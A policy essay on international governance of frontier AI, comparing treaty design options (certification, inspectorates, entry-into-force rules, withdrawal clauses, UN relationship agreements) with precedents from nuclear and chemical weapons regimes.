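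*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of certification. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments often fail to punish a violator because each waits for the others to act. Under the strong version, the punishment would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to stop it.

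The proposal copies existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee aviation but leaves them to regulate the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' laws against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks wary of those countries. It works without a founding treaty, which Harack counts as an advantage. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some bodies of this kind also check whether governments enforce the rules. This matters because a government can easily pass a strict law and then neglect to enforce it.

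Certification would expose fewer secrets than direct inspection, since the auditors would spend most of their time with officials. But auditors who rely on a regulator's files may miss whatever the regulator missed.

The trade threat is also weakest against the countries that matter most. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on a public list. Members of an AI organisation would find it at least as hard to ban every product made with American models, and customs officers could not tell which products those were. The system would work better with the United States and China as founders, because they could then use their markets and chips to get other countries to join.

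### From a network to an organisation

The safety institutes already have an international network. Ten countries and the EU agreed to create it in the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, and it began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It mainly compares methods and runs joint tests. In 2025, for example, members tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

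The network cannot demand a model from a developer or order a pause, and China is not a member. It also has no treaty or legal personality.

States could change that by turning the network into a treaty organisation, as they did with the association for marine navigation aids such as lighthouses and buoys. National lighthouse authorities founded the association in 1957. The *Convention on the International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation* opened for signature in Paris in January 2021. It took effect in August 2024, after 30 states had joined, and made the association an intergovernmental organisation with legal personality.

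The convention kept much of the old association intact. Governments should, where possible, be represented on the Council by someone from the national authority responsible for navigation aids. Authorities whose governments had not yet joined could stay on as associate members. Equipment manufacturers can also be members and give technical advice, but only states can vote. An AI network could copy these rules. The institutes would represent their governments, members would not lose their place while parliaments debated the treaty, and developers could offer expertise without controlling decisions.

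The change of status brought little new power. The organisation is still advisory and technical, and its standards are not compulsory. That is enough for lighthouses, because every shipping country gains from clear signals. An AI treaty would also have to give the converted network inspection rights, which would be much harder to negotiate than the change of status.

### Would governments be strict with their own companies?

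Recent American experience is not encouraging. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, but the final order asks for about a month. According to one adviser's account in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing the stricter draft after objections from industry, including his former AI adviser David Sacks.

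Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but said the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". Other countries have little reason to trust a review that one president can abolish and then restore.

Competition makes leniency tempting even for a government that takes the danger seriously. If the American lead over China is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, holding back a new model for 90 days could erase half of that lead. A treaty that imposed the same delay on both countries would prevent much of that loss, whether national or international staff did the testing.

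National regulators have powers that an international inspectorate would lack. They can fine a company, search its offices or take it to court, and their staff can hold security clearances. The EU also has binding rules and few frontier developers of its own to protect. But Helberg warned in Brussels in April that European regulation was pushing American companies away. So a regulator with no national champion may still face pressure from the government of the country that has one.

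### Would rivals believe them?

A strict regulator still has to convince foreign governments that it is strict. The criteria for the American review are confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. If American advocacy groups cannot see how their own government judges a model, the Chinese government has little reason to accept the results.

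Military AI is even harder for outsiders to observe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often regulate those uses through unpublished rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government has secret rules or none. Even if a country reported honestly on every civilian model, its rivals would still not know what its military was training.

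*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes between what domestic regulators and treaty inspectors need from controls on AI chips. A regulator can order a company to hand over its records and punish it for lying, but foreign inspectors have to consider that the company and its government might be lying together. Even Scholefield and colleagues, who would give most of the work to national institutes, say that international inspections might reduce suspicion between states.

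Nuclear inspection combines national and international oversight. Under the agreements that most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have signed, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them with its own measurements. An AI treaty could similarly let national institutes do most of the testing, while a small international team repeated some tests and visited some data centres. The team would need far fewer staff than a full inspectorate, but the United States and China would still have to let it in.

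## Who must join, when the treaty takes effect and how states leave

Inspectors could enter an American or Chinese data centre under a treaty only after that country had joined and the treaty had taken effect. Negotiators decide in advance how many states, and which ones, must join before a treaty takes effect. A badly chosen rule can block a treaty that most of the world supports. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect.

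### How a state joins

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not act against the treaty's basic purpose. A state ratifies internationally when it deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, as DIRCO, the South African foreign ministry, points out. A vote in parliament does not complete ratification. Most signatories of the agreement on China's new AI organisation have apparently not yet deposited this document.

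Accession lets a state that never signed a treaty join it later. It has the same legal effect as ratification but is possible only if the treaty or all its parties allow it, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for itself. To protect its neutrality, for example, Switzerland made a reservation about the IAEA's duty to report to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles, and an AI treaty should at least forbid reservations to its inspection provisions.

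Provisional application means states start to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it formally takes effect for them. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and applied it provisionally for the month before becoming a full party. Inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. The signatories of an AI treaty could similarly begin reporting incidents while their parliaments were still debating inspections.

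### Numbers, names and capabilities

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 18, including three of five named states | October 1956 | July 1957, after 9 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 22, including 17 states with a working reactor | September 1994 | October 1996, after 2 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | January 1993 | April 1997, after 4 years |
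| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | 60 | July 1998 | July 2002, after 4 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force; 35 of the 44 have ratified |

The five states in the IAEA's rule were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) lists eighteen ratifications by 16 July 1957, but only one of them, the Soviet Union's, came from the five. The other four deposited their ratifications on 29 July, and the statute took effect that day. The rule delayed the agency's start by about two weeks and ensured that it did not begin without the main nuclear powers.

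The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. The 65th ratification came at the end of October 1996, which gave undecided governments a deadline. The Clinton administration warned the Senate that if the United States ratified late, it could lose its place on the first Executive Council and American chemical companies could face trade restrictions. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the Convention took effect. Russia missed the date but joined that November.

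The Rome Statute also needed only a set number of ratifications to take effect, and the International Criminal Court has always operated without the United States, China or Russia as members. The court can still try some of their nationals for crimes committed in member countries. An AI inspectorate that began with sixty member countries, none of them home to a frontier developer, would have much less to inspect.

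Negotiators can also require that states with certain characteristics, such as nuclear reactors or high emissions, join before a treaty takes effect. The Convention on Nuclear Safety needed 22 parties, including 17 with a reactor that had already run. About thirty countries had one, so none of them could block the convention alone. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including developed countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which joined in 2004.

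An AI treaty could use shares of the world's AI computing power in the same way. The United States probably has well over half, so a threshold of 50% would require its membership without naming it. But it would be easier to check whether two named states had joined, because a threshold would first require governments to agree on figures that companies and armed forces prefer to keep secret.

The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. All 44 took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. According to CTBTO (2026), the commission preparing for the treaty, 188 countries have signed and 179 have ratified. The nine listed states whose ratifications are missing are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India objected to being listed during the negotiations and has never signed.

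The number of ratifications can also fall. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, a group in Washington. The parties can hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement. More than 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, its supporters could do little more than regret the lack of progress and urge the nine to ratify, in a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

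### The odds under each rule

Suppose that each named state has a 0.9 probability of ratifying, whatever the others do. The probability that all five states in the IAEA's rule ratify is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The probability of at least three is much higher:

P(at least 3 of 5) = 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.99

If each of the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty had a 0.9 probability of doing so, independently of the others, the probability that all 44 would ratify would be 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.01. Each state would need a probability of more than 0.98 to give the treaty even a 50% chance of taking effect.

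Governments don't decide independently, however. Russia copied the United States, and four of the IAEA's five states ratified on the same day. If all the named states always made the same choice, the probability of the treaty taking effect would be 0.9 under every rule. Compared with independent decisions, that is much higher for the 44-state rule and slightly lower for the three-of-five rule.

But 0.9 is also far too optimistic for some countries. India and Pakistan are rivals, as are the United States, China and Russia, and each can cite a rival's absence as a reason to wait. A named state can also hold out for concessions, because the treaty cannot take effect without it.

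A treaty on frontier AI would still do better to name the United States and China as states that must ratify before it takes effect. If each had a 30% chance of ratifying, independently of the other, there would be only a 9% chance that both did. If each was willing to ratify whenever the other did, that chance could be as high as 30%. Naming both makes it easier for each to ratify on that basis, because neither is bound by the treaty's limits until the other has ratified. The rule could also require ratification by a modest number of other states, without naming them.

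Without the United States, the treaty's members could still share incident reports and test the American models sold in their markets. But they could not inspect those models during training, and any limits they put on their own developers would send business to American ones. Without China, limits on American developers would likewise send business to Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that even an agreement between the two countries would last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, unless they could enforce it worldwide. The two should therefore be enough to bring the treaty into force, but they would soon need the other states to join.

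The negotiators should also plan for the possibility that either country does not ratify. The treaty could, for example, let the other parties vote after two years to bring the articles on reporting and testing into force among themselves and leave the limits on training for later, an option the test-ban treaty lacks.

### Monitoring without a treaty in force

Supporters of the test-ban treaty have nevertheless built most of its monitoring system. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and it has now lasted thirty years. The commission, which calls itself the CTBTO, has nearly 300 staff in Vienna and an annual budget of about $130 million.

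NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* notes that the treaty's monitoring protocol has an annex listing where the stations should go, so the commission did not have to design the network from scratch. More than 90% of the 337 planned facilities are running. They measure shockwaves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna processes the results, and within hours of a suspected explosion every signatory is told its location, time and depth. The system detected all of North Korea's declared tests.

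Governments pay for this even when they have not ratified the treaty. The United States, China and Russia had all paid in full at the end of 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project of the Hiroshima authorities. Governments also benefit, because national tsunami centres receive the data almost in real time.

The commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion, because members can request an inspection only once the treaty is in force. Until then, it can report tremors and radioactive gas in the air. It also cannot hold a state to the ban, which does not yet apply. North Korea never signed the treaty, so its tests broke no promise under it.

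An AI commission could start in the same way, but it could detect less from outside a country because a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, sends no signal across borders. Satellites can find large data centres by their size, heat and electrical substations, and Scher and colleagues think this works for sites with more than about 10,000 advanced chips. Satellite images would not show whether those chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Until the treaty took effect, the commission could do work that needs no right of entry, such as mapping data centres, training inspectors and practising inspections in countries that volunteered. For the most important facts, it would depend on what governments chose to report, as the US–China incident channel does.

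### The American choice

Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators voting have consented, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed in 1997 with 74 votes. The test-ban treaty got only 48 in October 1999. President Barack Obama said in 2009 that he would ask the Senate again, but he never did.

Senators also attach conditions. When the United States joined the IAEA, it declared that any amendment to the statute must go to the Senate, and that it would leave if members adopted one the Senate had formally rejected. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate insisted that no samples leave American territory for analysis, and in 1998 Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The Convention's ban on reservations did not prevent either restriction. An AI treaty would probably face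 similar conditions, and a president who could turn inspectors away from an AI developer could defeat much of the treaty's purpose.

The alternative is an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally without a two-thirds vote. There are two main kinds. Congress can authorise such an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did when the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948. The president can also make one under existing legal authority, as Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016.

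An agreement of the second kind would be enough for an incident channel or a scientific network, but probably not for an inspectorate. A president cannot use it to create new duties for private companies, and foreign inspectors would need authority under American law to enter a private data centre. Congress would therefore have to legislate in any case. Ordinary legislation usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and a majority in the House of Representatives, so passing it is only somewhat easier than winning 67 Senate votes for a treaty. But the same law could approve the agreement, give inspectors access and protect them from prosecution for reporting what they found.

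Senate consent might give other governments more confidence, but it doesn't stop the United States from leaving. Presidents have long claimed the power to withdraw from treaties on their own. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved, because of Russian violations.

### A framework first, or one full treaty

States could also begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and duties, creates a conference of the parties, and leaves the details to later treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework on AI could bring together governments that would otherwise form rival groups, such as an American-led group concerned with safety and a Chinese-led group concerned with sharing benefits. It would also avoid fixing detailed rules before anyone understood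 the technology well enough to write them.

The main drawback of adding agreements to a framework convention is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN's framework convention on climate change did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Protocols on biological safety and genetic resources took effect 10 and 21 years after the Convention on Biological Diversity. Villalobos and Maas give the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a fast example. Governments concluded it less than three years after its framework convention, and it took effect about four months after the convention did.

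The Montreal case is encouraging for AI in one way, because a few companies made most of the chemicals, just as a few train frontier models. But those companies could sell substitutes. A frontier developer has nothing comparable to sell in place of a more capable model, so its government would probably resist limits for longer.

Protocols also let states choose which obligations to accept. The United States could join a framework convention whose principles it supports, vote at the convention's conferences and stay out of the protocol on inspections. A full treaty makes inspection a condition of membership, but fewer states may join.

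Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid treaty that would cover most AI issues in general terms but include detailed duties and immediate verification where states already agree. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could offer market access or shared benefits to members that complied. The deadlines are the weakest part, because governments can negotiate for years without agreeing, as the nuclear powers have on disarmament. Villalobos and Maas also find agreement in UN resolutions that AI should be safe and benefit everyone, but this is far from agreement on who may enter a data centre.

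A workable hybrid would put reporting, common tests and a small inspectorate in the first treaty, and leave numerical limits on training to a protocol. If negotiations on the limits then failed, the inspectors would still have work to do. Starting with principles and adding inspectors later would repeat much of what the UN's Global Dialogue already does.

### How states leave

| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal |
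|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | No period stated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Six months |
| Outer Space Treaty | One year |
| Rome Statute | One year |
| Both MIRI drafts | 12 months |

North Korea has shown that a short notice period can achieve little. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal a day before the period ended. It left the IAEA in June 1994. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it had to wait only one more day. Other governments disputed this, but inspectors had already gone. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and UN sanctions since then have not made it give up its weapons.

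The recent American withdrawals involved longer notice. In January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement, and both departures took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration said the country would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

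The year's notice before the United States left the World Health Organization gave the organisation time to plan for losing a large contributor, but it did not preserve cooperation. Trump ordered officials to halt future payments and recall American staff working with the organisation as soon as possible. An AI treaty would need inspections to continue until a state's withdrawal takes effect.

For limits on training, the speed of AI is a stronger argument for long notice of withdrawal than for short notice, even though members may not want to stay under rules that technology has overtaken. North Korea took almost four years to test a bomb after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the speed that If Anyone Builds It gives for Nvidia's H100 chip, a country with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling for a training run in MIRI's proposed treaty, in under three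 hours at full capacity. A run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days. Real training is less efficient, but even at a third of that speed the larger run would take about five weeks. Ninety days' notice would therefore be useful only if the country kept its chips under inspection throughout.

Both MIRI drafts go further by requiring the departing country, during the 12 months, to hand over its large groups of AI chips and its most advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A country may leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and a government in that position is unlikely to surrender its most valuable computers.

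They suggest some ways to make refusal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Each measure would give a foreign government power over much of a country's economy, and the switches would be an obvious target for hackers.

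A more acceptable clause would require 12 months' notice, ban the departing country from starting large training runs during that time, and keep inspectors in place until it left. The council would have to meet within days, and the other members could suspend their own limits if the departing country stopped cooperating. The clause would not stop a determined government, but expelling the inspectors early would clearly breach the treaty and warn everyone else.

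The IAEA's statute has two other useful rules on leaving. Members could not normally leave during its first five years, but under the text the IAEA publishes, a country may withdraw whenever it is unwilling to accept an amendment. Five years is a long time in AI, but a two-year ban would give a new inspectorate a chance to prove itself. The right to leave over an amendment would be especially important under MIRI's November 2025 draft, because a council that might consist of only the United States and China could amend the agreement for everyone.

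## The relationship agreement with the United Nations

A relationship agreement sets out how a new organisation will work with the United Nations, which is still unsettled when the organisation's founding treaty takes effect. Most of the agreement covers routine matters such as reports, travel papers and budgets. It can also give the organisation a channel to the Security Council, the only body that can order every UN member to impose sanctions. The main dispute about these agreements is whether that channel would strengthen an AI inspectorate or expose it to the veto.

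### From mandate to entry into force

The organisation first needs authority from its members, usually in the founding treaty. The IAEA's statute lets its board make an agreement with the UN if the agency's plenary, the General Conference, approves. The statute also requires the agreement to commit the agency to sending the UN reports and considering UN resolutions about its work, according to the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959).

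The UN side also needs a mandate, which the General Assembly gives by resolution, normally asking the Secretary-General to negotiate. For the IAEA, it instead chose an advisory committee on atomic energy, whose report the United Nations (1957) published. A UN meeting record lists the committee's seven members as Brazil, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All seven also sat on the IAEA's preparatory commission, so these governments were on both sides of the negotiation.

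That probably made agreement easier. The two bodies approved a text on 24 June 1957, five weeks before the IAEA's statute took effect, and disagreed about only one word. The agreement was in force by mid-November.

The International Criminal Court had a draft even earlier but waited much longer. Its preparatory commission adopted the draft in October 2001, nine months before the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect. According to the International Criminal Court's *Report on the negotiated Draft Relationship Agreement* (2004), the General Assembly did not ask the Secretary-General to conclude an agreement until December 2003. The two sides then needed only two two-day rounds of talks and an exchange of letters.

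After the negotiations, each side's plenary approves the text and an authorised officer usually signs it, but the order varies across these five agreements. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, and the OPCW both signed before plenary approval.

| | IAEA | Seabed Authority | Test-ban commission | OPCW | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN mandate | 1115 (XI), January 1957 | 51/34, December 1996 | 54/65, December 1999 | 51/230, May 1997 | 58/79, December 2003 |
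| Negotiators | UN committee of seven states; IAEA preparatory commission | The two secretariats | The two secretariats | UN Secretariat; chairman of the OPCW Conference | UN Secretariat; delegation led by the Court's Presidency |
| Organisation's approval | General Conference, 23 October 1957 | Assembly, 27 March 1997 | Commission, 5 May 2000 | Conference, 17 May 2001 | Assembly of States Parties, 7 September 2004 |
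| UN approval | 1145 (XII), 14 November 1957 | 52/27, 26 November 1997 | 54/280, 15 June 2000 | 55/283, 7 September 2001 | 58/318, 13 September 2004 |
| Who concluded it | The two plenaries, by approving it | The two Secretaries-General, 14 March 1997 | Secretary-General and Executive Secretary, 26 May 2000 | Deputy Secretary-General and Director-General, 17 October 2000 | Secretary-General and Court President, 4 October 2004 |
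| Provisional application | None | From signature | None | From signature | By UN decision, from 13 September 2004 |
| Entry into force | 14 November 1957 | 26 November 1997 | 15 June 2000 | 2001 | 4 October 2004 |

Provisional application let the Seabed Authority start working with the UN more than eight months before their agreement formally took effect. The General Assembly had asked for provisional application in its original mandate, according to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement concerning the Relationship between the United Nations and the International Seabed* (1997). The Authority's plenary approved the text 13 days after the signature, as the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Assembly relating to the Agreement concerning the relationship* (1997) records. The OPCW's talks took far longer, and its Conference did not endorse a draft until July 1999, more than two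 years after the UN was ready to negotiate.

The commission preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty has a relationship agreement with the United Nations, although the treaty is still not in force. The states that had signed the treaty gave the commission the standing of an international organisation, with authority to make agreements, as a note from the United Nations (2000) explains. This was the UN's first relationship agreement with a preparatory commission, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement*. The agreement took effect about six months after the UN's mandate. An AI commission could use the same method if its own treaty were delayed.

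### Two routes into the UN system

None of the five is a specialised agency. Under Article 57 of the UN Charter, specialised agencies work in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. The Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 states, negotiates an agreement with each agency under Article 63, which the General Assembly must then approve. The World Tourism Organization became a specialised agency this way in 2003. A related organisation such as the IAEA deals directly with the General Assembly, without going through the Council.

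Whether the body becomes a specialised agency or a related organisation affects how the UN can supervise it. The Economic and Social Council may coordinate the specialised agencies through consultation and recommendations, and the General Assembly may examine their administrative budgets. A related organisation accepts only the supervision in its own agreement, though this can still be considerable. The IAEA, for example, agreed to send its annual budget to the UN so that the General Assembly could comment on the administrative side.

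Direct approval seems better for an inspectorate, because the Economic and Social Council has no responsibility for international security. An agency that offered training and technical standards, as China's World AI Cooperation Organization does, would suit the specialised-agency route better. The Security Council does not vote on either kind of agreement, so neither the United States nor China could veto either.

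An AI inspectorate that chose direct approval would need full immunities in its founding treaty, because the 1947 convention on immunities covers only specialised agencies.

### Article 2 of the Rome Statute

Under Article 2 of the Rome Statute, the Assembly of States Parties, the International Criminal Court's plenary, approves the relationship agreement, and the Court's President then concludes it on the Court's behalf. Article 3 uses the same method for the headquarters agreement. The Assembly approved the text of the relationship agreement by consensus on 7 September 2004, according to the Court's *Projet d'accord négocié régissant les relations entre la Cour pénale internationale* (2004). President Philippe Kirsch signed it 27 days later, and it took effect immediately.

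This was the Assembly's second approval. It had accepted the preparatory commission's draft in 2002, but the talks with the UN changed the wording. For example, the negotiators discussed making the UN's cooperation subject to its "practices", but rejected the word as too ambiguous and referred instead to UN rules as international law defines them. They also dropped an article on settling disputes, because relationship agreements usually don't have one. The Court thought these changes improved the text without altering its substance, but it still had to go back to its members for approval.

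The second vote delayed the agreement very little and prevented any later claim that the Court's officials had accepted terms the members had never seen. The OPCW's process was less orderly. According to OPCW records, its Executive Council let the Director-General sign before the Conference had approved the final text.

This seems to have harmed nobody, and it got cooperation started. But the members of an AI body may include rivals looking for reasons to dispute an inconvenient report. Its founding treaty should specify who approves the relationship agreement and who concludes it, as the Rome Statute does, and expressly allow the agreement to be applied provisionally in the meantime.

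### The usual clauses

The UN normally begins a relationship agreement by recognising the organisation's autonomy. It recognises the IAEA as an "autonomous international organization", the OPCW as an "independent, autonomous" one, and the International Criminal Court as an independent judicial institution with legal personality (United Nations, 2004). These qualities come from the founding treaty, but recognition makes it hard for the UN to deny them later.

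The organisation's promises in return vary more. The IAEA agreed to act "in conformity with" UN policies on disarmament. The OPCW agreed only to act "with due regard" to them, according to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition* (2001). The Court recognises the UN's responsibilities but makes no promise about UN policies. An AI inspectorate should promise no more than due regard, because the General Assembly could adopt an AI policy that conflicts with the treaty the inspectors enforce.

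The draft of the IAEA's agreement described the agency as "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. "Primarily" was the only disputed word, and the negotiators removed it and recorded separately that the agency would have "the leading position in this field". An AI body would enter a more crowded field, because the UN's scientific panel, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO already work on AI. It would do better to claim a narrow task, such as inspecting frontier developers, than to claim leadership on AI in general.

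**Reports.** The IAEA must report to the General Assembly at every regular session, and to the Security Council when appropriate. It must also tell both about any non-compliance that its board finds. The International Criminal Court "may" report if it thinks fit, and it has done so, starting with a report to the General Assembly covering 2004 (International Criminal Court, 2005). That discretion suits a court, which has reasons to keep governments at a distance, but an inspectorate needs a duty to report because its members might otherwise vote not to.

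**Information.** Both sides promise to exchange documents, except confidential ones. In the IAEA's agreement, the exception does not apply when the Security Council asks for information it needs to protect international peace. The OPCW's agreement limits the exception in a similar way. The Seabed Authority must also help the Council on request, but the Council must protect any confidential information it receives.

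**Attendance.** The UN Secretary-General may attend the organisation's main meetings without a vote, and the head of the organisation can usually attend the General Assembly on similar terms. The head may address the Security Council only by invitation. The OPCW's Director-General also needs a mandate from the OPCW's Executive Council to give the Security Council information, so a majority of the governments on the Executive Council could prevent a briefing.

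Each side can propose items for the other's agenda. This is useful because the Security Council sets its agenda by a procedural vote, which needs nine of its 15 members and cannot be vetoed. In December 2014, the Council put human rights in North Korea on its agenda even though China and Russia voted against doing so.

The IAEA's agreement committed the UN to enabling the agency to request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on legal questions about its work. The OPCW must first take each question to the General Assembly, which decides whether to ask it. In the agreements with the test-ban commission, the Seabed Authority and the International Criminal Court, the provisions on the ICJ cover only supplying it with information.

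An AI body would benefit from a standing right to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, since states will argue about what "training" or "access" means. But the right would cover only questions within the body's work. In 1996 the Court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of using nuclear weapons, because it fell outside the organisation's work. If the founding treaty defined the inspectors' work too narrowly, an agreement with the UN could not correct that.

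**Travel documents.** Staff may use the UN laissez-passer, an official travel document. The test-ban commission considered this particularly important for its work around the world. States that have joined the UN's immunities convention recognise the document when IAEA staff carry it. OPCW officials can rely on it only where an instrument on the OPCW's immunities provides for it. Missing immunity agreements could therefore also slow an inspector at the border.

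**Money and staff.** The UN and the organisation usually agree to adopt similar budget practices and employment terms. The IAEA and the Seabed Authority joined the UN pension fund, which helps recruits who want to move between organisations. The UN rarely offers money. The UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the International Criminal Court* (2004) required full repayment for any help the UN gave the Court. The Security Council has since referred the situations in Darfur and Libya to the Court and left the Court's members to pay for the investigations.

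### The IAEA's referrals

People who favour a link to the Security Council argue that an organisation's own penalties are weak. Losing the IAEA's help, or even IAEA membership, would not worry a government that is ready to build a bomb. The Security Council can freeze assets, ban trade or authorise force, and its decisions bind states that never joined the treaty.

North Korea is the best evidence for both supporters and sceptics of reporting to the Security Council. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Council in April 1993, and in May the Council urged it to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admit inspectors. After the board reported it again in February 2003, the Council met in April but could not agree even on a statement. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea's first bomb test in 2006.

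From then until the end of 2017, the Council repeatedly tightened those sanctions by unanimous vote, with Chinese and Russian support. The sanctions made the programme more expensive but did not end it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored violations. The panel's mandate had to be renewed about once a year, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date.

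The first Iranian referral had more effect. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and by December the Council had imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions. The UN sanctions contributed to the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, although American and European sanctions on oil and banking probably hurt Iran more.

The Council's resolution on the 2015 agreement also allowed a veto to restore sanctions on Iran instead of blocking them. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China dispute that this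 was lawful, so two of the states best able to undermine the sanctions do not recognise them.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council again. It had found Iran in non-compliance 15 months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). China and Russia voted against the report, so they would probably veto any new sanctions.

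Iran's ambassador called the referral a "political tool" and said that war had made inspections impossible. The United States, which was fighting Iran, had put the resolution forward with Britain, France and Germany. This made it easy to allege bias, though it doesn't make the finding wrong. Afterwards, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Evidently, an agency still needs access to a state's buildings after reporting it to the Council.

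Syria's case shows how little a referral can achieve. In June 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council over a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the agency thought was very likely a reactor. The Council discussed the case behind closed doors in July and took no action. Nobody put a resolution to a vote, because a Russian or Chinese veto was sure to defeat it.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

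The Security Council and an inspectorate can work well together when the permanent members agree. In September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons on a fast timetable, and the Security Council made the order binding the same night. The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country nine months later.

The cooperation failed when investigators began to assign blame. OPCW inspectors could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to identify who. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW and UN investigation to do that. It attributed several attacks to the Syrian government and others to the Islamic State group. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Between 24 October and 17 November, Russia vetoed three resolutions that would have extended the investigation, which then closed.

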